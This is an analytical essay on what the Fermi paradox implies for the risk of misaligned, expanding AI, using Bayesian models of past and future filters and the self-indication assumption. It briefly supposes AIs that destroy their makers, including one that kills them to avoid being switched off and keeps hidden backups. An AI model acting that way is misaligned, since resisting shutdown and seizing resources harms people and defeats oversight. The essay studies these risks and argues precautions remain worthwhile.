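Risk-averse AIs might still hide, so a universe full of them could stay quiet. But an AI that values each extra paperclip as much as the last cares only about the average number it can expect to make. It should gamble on expanding if it thinks the universe is worth more than 100 times as much as one hidden star system. Hidden AIs could destroy the gamblers before we saw them only if they had weapons near every place where one might appear, which would mean that someone had already expanded.

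Another comment suggests that one early AI has done this, and lets species reach our level but forbids them to settle galaxies. Like the killer probes discussed above, such an AI would itself have expanded successfully, so it could not be the filter.

### Quiet machines

An AI might also expand without our noticing. Ivliev thinks any civilisation with a self-extending, AI-run industry in space would quietly send out at least some probes. The probes would be small, spend long periods dormant, rarely send signals, limit how often they copied themselves, and avoid planets with life. A civilisation could reach about 10,000 star systems within 100 light years by launching one probe a year for 10,000 years. If each successful probe made two or three more, there would be a million to a billion sites within a few million years. None of this would produce the waste heat that astronomers look for in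 other galaxies.

Ivliev argues that cheap probes strengthen the Fermi paradox, because even one old civilisation in our part of the Galaxy should have sent some here. Civilisations might have sent fewer probes than expected, they might all have agreed not to send any, or we might have overlooked the probes. Ivliev prefers the explanation that no such civilisation arose close enough to reach us. He places the filter before self-sufficient industry in space, and accepts that AI might destroy some civilisations before they get that far. *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Tomaswick, 2026), a news article about Ivliev's paper, wrongly takes it to mean that successful civilisations exist but live quietly.

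His evidence is weaker than the evidence against loud expansion. A dormant probe in the Solar System could have escaped notice, so quiet probes from an expanding AI might be here already. But unless nearly all expanding AIs are quiet, the loud ones still limit *q*. If 99 per cent are quiet and we have missed all of those, an *n* of a million falls to 10,000, and *q* still can't be much above three in 10,000.

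The AIs people fear most also seem unlikely to be quiet. Ivliev's probes preserve knowledge, study other worlds and leave living planets alone. An AI that took its makers' planet apart for raw materials would have no obvious reason to leave other planets untouched. Quiet expansion would better suit an AI that killed its makers because they threatened to switch it off, and then wanted only a few safe backups.

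### Reading too much into an empty sky

The 2011 post on low-priority risks argued that if life is not unique, one other technological civilisation in the observable universe should be enough to leave traces we could see. Since we see none, and in particular no paperclip makers, the post suggested that "unfriendly AI could not be the most dangerous existential risk".

The argument does not support a claim this strong. Life could exist on a billion planets without producing a second technological civilisation, so we would learn little about *n* from knowing that life is not unique. Even if exactly one other civilisation could have produced an expansion we would notice, and it had a 50 per cent chance of building an expanding AI, we would still have a 50 per cent chance of seeing no such AI.

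We also can't infer from the silence how AI compares with other dangers. If *n* is 0.01, AI could destroy half of all civilisations at our stage and pandemics only one in 100. AI would then be by far the greater danger, yet the sky would almost certainly be empty. A commenter on the post pointed out that the sky is empty of colonisers of every kind, and that this was a puzzle long before anyone worried about paperclip-maximising AI. The silence also puts no limit on how many AIs kill their makers without then spreading into space.

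Another commenter there started with a 70 per cent probability that intelligence is rare, 20 per cent that it is common and visible, 5 per cent that it is common but invisible, and 5 per cent that it is common but destroys itself. The silence rules out the second possibility, which raises the probability that intelligence is rare to 87.5 per cent, but the probability that it is common but destroys itself only to 6.25 per cent.

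*Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes a sceptic named Rodgers, who made the same mistake more bluntly. Rodgers compared the technological singularity to extraterrestrial life and said that "if it were there, we would have seen it by now". This follows only if many other civilisations have already had the chance to build a runaway AI.

*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* is more careful, because it says that something must limit our growth "unless we are unique". It concludes that we have no good reason to worry about AIs that consume ever more resources, but many reasons to worry about the Great Filter. This gives too little weight to the exception. If civilisations are rare enough, nearly every one is alone in its past light cone, including any about to build an expanding AI.

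## How much should the argument change estimates of AI risk?

The empty sky suggests that expanding AIs have been rare so far. How much this should lower our estimate of the chance that we will build one depends on why they have been rare. If the reason is that almost no civilisation has ever reached our stage, the empty sky should not change our estimate of the danger to us.

### Three possible worlds

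Suppose that only three kinds of world are possible:

- In World R, the filter is in the past. No other civilisation has reached our stage, and we have a 50 per cent chance of making an expanding AI.
- In World F, a million other civilisations have reached our stage, and a silent future filter stops practically all of them.
- In World C, a million others have reached our stage, and half of them have made expanding AIs.

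Before looking at the sky, we give World R a probability of 50 per cent, World F 10 per cent and World C 40 per cent. For simplicity, assume that any expanding AI we made would be misaligned and would destroy us, and that we would notice an expansion by anyone else. Our chance of making such an AI is practically zero in World F and 50 per cent in the other two, so overall it is

$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.45$$

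We then see that the sky is empty. This was certain in World R and practically certain in World F, but in World C its probability was about e^−500,000. Without World C, the chance becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0}{0.5 + 0.1} \approx 0.42$$

The silence rules out World C, which had a 40 per cent probability, but the risk from AI falls by only three percentage points because most of that probability shifts to World R, where AI is just as dangerous. The probability of World F also rises, from 10 to 17 per cent. If World F's filter kills everyone, the total chance of disaster rises slightly, from 55 to 58 per cent.

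The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours worlds with more observers in our situation. World F has a million times as many civilisations at our stage as World R, so under SIA its weight is 0.1 × 1,000,000, against 0.5 × 1 for World R. The probability of World R falls to five in a million, and the chance that we make an expanding AI falls to 2.5 in a million. World F becomes 99.9995 per cent probable, so we should expect something other than an expanding AI to stop us.

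### Changing the assumptions

The starting probabilities were arbitrary. These are the results for some others:

| Starting probabilities of Worlds R, F and C | Chance of an expanding AI before looking | After seeing an empty sky | After also applying SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 10%, 40% | 45% | 42% | 1 in 400,000 |
| 90%, 1%, 9% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 45% | 25% | 1 in 2 million |
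| 1%, 10%, 89% | 45% | 4.5% | 1 in 20 million |
| 50%, 1 in a million, 50% | 50% | 50% | 17% |

Once World C is ruled out, only the relative probability of the other two worlds matters. Someone who was almost sure that civilisations are common, as in the fourth row, should cut their estimate of the risk from AI to a tenth, but should also now think it 91 per cent likely that a silent filter lies ahead.

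SIA has a large effect even on someone who considers a future filter extremely unlikely. In the last row, World F starts with a probability of one in a million and ends up twice as probable as World R. But the effect depends on how many civilisations World F contains. If it contained ten instead of a million, the chance of an expanding AI would fall only to 17 per cent, using the probabilities in the first row.

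We might also be wrong to assume that we would notice other expansions. If they move at nearly the speed of light, some of World C's civilisations could still see an empty sky. With the starting probabilities in the first row, the results depend on how many do:

| Share of World C's civilisations that see an empty sky | Chance of an expanding AI without SIA | With SIA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 1 in 400,000 |
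| 1% | 42% | 2% |
| 10% | 42% | 14% |
| All | 45% | 40% |

Unseen expansion hardly matters without SIA, because the silence had barely changed the estimate. It matters a great deal under SIA, because World C is as populous as World F and started out four times as probable. SIA leads us to expect other civilisations, and if expansion can go unseen, those civilisations could be about to lose control of their AIs, as we might be.

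However, a large share is hard to justify, because fast expansion also uses up the places where new civilisations could arise. World C's civilisations would have to be so far apart, or arise so close together in time, that most of them appeared before any expansion front could arrive.

### Two dangers that exclude each other

In the three-world example, we can't face both a future filter and an expanding AI. The economist James Miller builds on this observation in *When two existential risks are better than one* (2018). He calls the two risks anti-correlated and uses Bayesian models to ask what we should think if we had good evidence for both. He concludes that humanity should possibly be more optimistic in that case than if it had good evidence for only one.

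A medical example shows how this could be true. Suppose that nobody can have both of two fatal diseases, that each affects 10 per cent of people, and that the other 80 per cent are healthy. Each disease has a test that always detects it but also gives a false positive for 10 per cent of healthy people. What two positive results mean depends on how often people with one disease test positive for the other:

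| False positives among people with the other disease | Chance of being healthy after one positive test | After two positive tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 42% | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 98% |

In the first row, the second positive result makes it more likely that the patient is sick. In the second row, a sick person hardly ever gets two positive results, so a patient who does is probably healthy and got two false positives.

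Miller's conclusion applies to us only if each danger makes evidence for the other much rarer than it would be if we were safe. This is plausible in one direction. The ruins of many dead civilisations would be good evidence for a future filter, but if civilisations usually ended in expanding AIs, astronomers would be very unlikely to find such ruins, because the AIs would have used those planets, and probably ours, for something else.

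It is less plausible in the other direction. Our evidence that AI is dangerous comes mainly from AI systems on Earth, which could behave just as badly on a planet about to be destroyed by something else. In the medical example, suppose that half the people with the first disease also test positive for the second, while only one in 1,000 with the second test positive for the first. A patient with two positive results then has only a 14 per cent chance of being healthy and, if ill, almost certainly has the first disease, which corresponds to the filter.

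Turchin and Yampolskiy, in *"Cheating Death in Damascus" Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, summarise a simpler part of Miller's reasoning: if misaligned AI is a serious danger, the absence of any visible expansion makes an early filter more likely than a late one. This is the move from World C to World R, and it offers no protection from our own AI. Miller evidently did not think it did, since *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* (Miller, 2023) cautiously put humanity's chance of surviving artificial superintelligence at 10 to 40 per cent.

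### Direct evidence about AI

People can also misread the silence as evidence that AI is dangerous. A commenter on *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* imagines a clever arguer who says that some civilisations surely wanted to reach us, and since none did, something must have destroyed them, quite possibly AI. The commenter considers this exactly as bad as the post's own argument that the silence is a reason to worry less about AI, which the commenter thinks deserves no weight at all. The arguer's version doesn't account for why we see no AIs that outlived their makers, and the post's version has the same problem with civilisations that survived their AIs, since we don't see those either.

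That is nearly right for anyone who rejects SIA and already thought World R fairly likely. For them, almost all of the risk from AI comes from the 50 per cent chance in World R, and astronomical observations don't bear on that figure. If research on AI systems raised it to 80 per cent, the overall chance of making an expanding AI would rise from 42 to 67 per cent. If research lowered it to 10 per cent, the overall chance would fall to 8 per cent.

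Progress in AI may also help us distinguish World R from World F. Suppose that in World F only one civilisation in 1,000 survives long enough to build AI systems as capable as ours, while in World R we had a one in two chance of getting this far. Our progress is then 500 times as probable in World R. Without SIA, the probability of World F falls from 17 to 0.04 per cent. With SIA, the odds in favour of World F fall from 200,000 to 1 to 400 to 1, which still leaves it almost certain. But if World F's filter is a silent disaster that AI itself causes, such as a war that ends before machines can maintain themselves, every civilisation there might get as far as we have, and our progress would not be evidence against World F.

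In *The Great Filter isn't magic either*, Armstrong notes that 20 bits of information are enough to overcome odds of a million to one. A bit is evidence that doubles the odds, so 20 bits multiply them by about a million. Finding 20 independent bits is difficult. Ten studies that all find AI systems misbehaving may greatly raise the estimated probability of an AI disaster, but they are evidence against World F only if such misbehaviour is rarer there.

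Armstrong also shows that the same evidence can raise our estimate of a danger and lower the chance that it is the filter. Suppose we put the risk of nuclear war at 10 per cent, then build a thorough model from a lot of good data and find that it is 20 per cent. This is bad news, but it nearly rules out a risk of 99.99 per cent or so, which a filter would need. A paper that lowers the estimate to 5 per cent because earlier work had missed key facts could raise the chance that nuclear war is the filter, since there might be other key facts that everyone has missed.

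How much weight to give the SIA result is harder to decide. The blog post *New Approaches on What the Fermi Paradox Means for the Future* (2020), an account of a talk by Miller, warns that arguments about such large questions tend to end in something like religious prophecy or a horror story. The post takes this as a sign that they may reflect the human mind more than the future. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't refute the argument. Hanson's method, described earlier, weights each rule's answer by how plausible the rule is. If we give SIA a 10 per cent weight, the chance of an expanding AI falls from 42 to about 37 per cent, and the chance of a silent filter rises from 17 to 25 per cent. For someone who gives SIA little weight, the argument's main effect is to add the danger of a silent filter to that of an expanding AI.

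### Has every precaution already failed?

In his original essay, Hanson argued that if we can't find improbable steps in our past, we should look for plausible disasters and take them especially seriously. He suggested that we might protect ecosystems even if that substantially slowed economic growth, take special care with physics experiments that could destroy the world, and give much higher priority to projects like Biosphere 2, a type of sealed habitat where some people might survive a catastrophe.

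The problem with this advice is that if the filter lies ahead, other civilisations probably worked out the same argument, took precautions and failed anyway. Miller compares humanity to someone about to climb a mountain who believes that everyone else who tried has died. Carl Shulman turned the problem into an argument in *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012), which begins with a story from decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, and Death finds him there, as Death had always expected to. Similarly, Shulman argues, if almost all civilisations fail, then our adopting a strategy is strong evidence that it won't work.

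The strength of the evidence depends on how common the strategy is. If 100,000 of World F's million civilisations adopted it, the silence implies a success rate of at most about three in 100,000. If only one in a million adopted it, the silence is almost no evidence about whether it works. Shulman therefore allows for exceptions, such as a strategy that became possible only through a bizarre fluke. He also accepts that a common strategy could improve our chances while leaving us almost certain to fail. But knowledge of the Great Filter is too common to save a civilisation by itself.

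Miller and Felton (2017), in *The Fermi paradox, Bayes' rule, and existential risk management*, draw practical advice from the same idea. In passages that Turchin and Yampolskiy quote, they argue that we should put less trust in strategies that are cheap, have few side effects and seem likely to succeed, because other civilisations are most likely to have tried them. They recommend looking for knowledge that earlier civilisations could not have had. For example, if the universe had not expanded enough a billion years ago for anyone to detect dark energy, we should try especially hard to find a use for that discovery. They also want astronomers to look for planets that physics experiments have destroyed.

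They suggest that the lack of visible alien civilisations should make us slightly more willing to try to build a self-improving AI, because such an attempt might produce a paperclip maximiser that spreads through the universe. We see no paperclip maximisers, so few civilisations can have tried, and this may be one of the rare strategies that have not already failed.

The inference is weak even if the filter does lie ahead. Many civilisations may have tried and died of something else before they finished, or the attempt may usually end in a disaster that leaves no machines behind. If the filter is in the past, the advice is dangerous. Suppose that rushing to build such an AI raises the chance of disaster in World R from 50 to 60 per cent, while in World F it raises the chance of survival from one in a million to one in 1,000. These are the average effects on our chance of survival:

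| View of SIA | Loss in World R (percentage points) | Gain in World F (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reject it | 8.3 | 0.02 |
| Give it a 10% weight | 7.5 | 0.025 |
| Accept it | 0.00005 | 0.1 |

Only someone who is almost certain of SIA should want to rush.

Turchin and Yampolskiy propose to escape Shulman's trap by acting at random. If typical reasoning leads every civilisation to the same fatal mistake, humanity could let chance decide which technologies to pursue or give up. If 100 civilisations have died before us, seven random yes-or-no choices would give 128 possible combinations, and at best about a 1 per cent chance of survival. They recognise that if every civilisation acted randomly, most would die of avoidable bad choices, so they suggest first tossing a coin to decide whether to act randomly at all.

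Vladimir Slepnev, in a comment they quote, offers a better version. You are taking an exam in which you must guess what fruit the examiner is thinking of, and you know that a student as clever as you has already failed. That student probably said "apple", so you should avoid the most obvious answer instead of picking a fruit at random. But even this advice is good only if you are confident that others have already taken the exam. In World R nobody has, and the obvious precautions against a dangerous AI may be the best ones.

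### Where our choices matter

Fatalists also give too little weight to the worlds in which we might succeed. Suppose that a precaution raises our chance of survival by a tenth, from 50 to 55 per cent in World R and from 1 to 1.1 in a million in World F. Someone who rejects SIA should expect a gain of about 4.2 percentage points, almost all of it from World R. Someone who accepts SIA should expect a much smaller gain, but about 70 per cent of it still comes from World R. They think World F is 200,000 times as probable as World R, but the precaution adds 500,000 times as much to our chance of survival in World R as in World F. If we want humanity to last, we should therefore act mainly as if it can. Precautions against misaligned AI remain worthwhile even for people who think we will probably never build one.

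This reasoning applies to someone who cares only about our own long-term survival. *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the choice as one made by everyone in our position, across universes with early and late filters. Money spent on preventing a late filter helps only in universes where the filter is late, but these contain more civilisations like ours, so the post concludes that the spending can still be justified. It also argues that a late filter is not bad news, because a universe with a late filter contains more life than one with an early filter. Hanson replied in the comments that this may be true from a God's-eye view, but that he wants information to help himself and his descendants. For people who know they have passed every earlier step, he argued, it is discouraging to learn that the largest one lies ahead.

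Armstrong gives a further reply to fatalism, asking whether the people who run the world take the Great Filter seriously, or ever will. If leaders in any civilisation are very unlikely to do so, a civilisation whose leaders did would be unusual, and the failure of the others would be weaker evidence about its own chances. The ideal would be to persuade powerful people and also find evidence that persuading them had been very hard, although success would itself be some evidence that it was not so hard.

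The two kinds of world call for partly different precautions. Hanson's sealed habitats might save some people from a plague or a war, but they would be little use against a superintelligence that was taking over the planet. Research on how to control AI would not stop a physics accident. The right balance of spending depends on the ratio between World R and World F, so research into our past can help decide it. For example, if chemists showed that life begins easily, and the odds shifted from 5 to 1 in favour of World R to 2 to 1 in favour of World F, the chance of an expanding AI, calculated without SIA, would fall from 42 to 17 per cent. Silent dangers would then deserve a much larger share of the effort.
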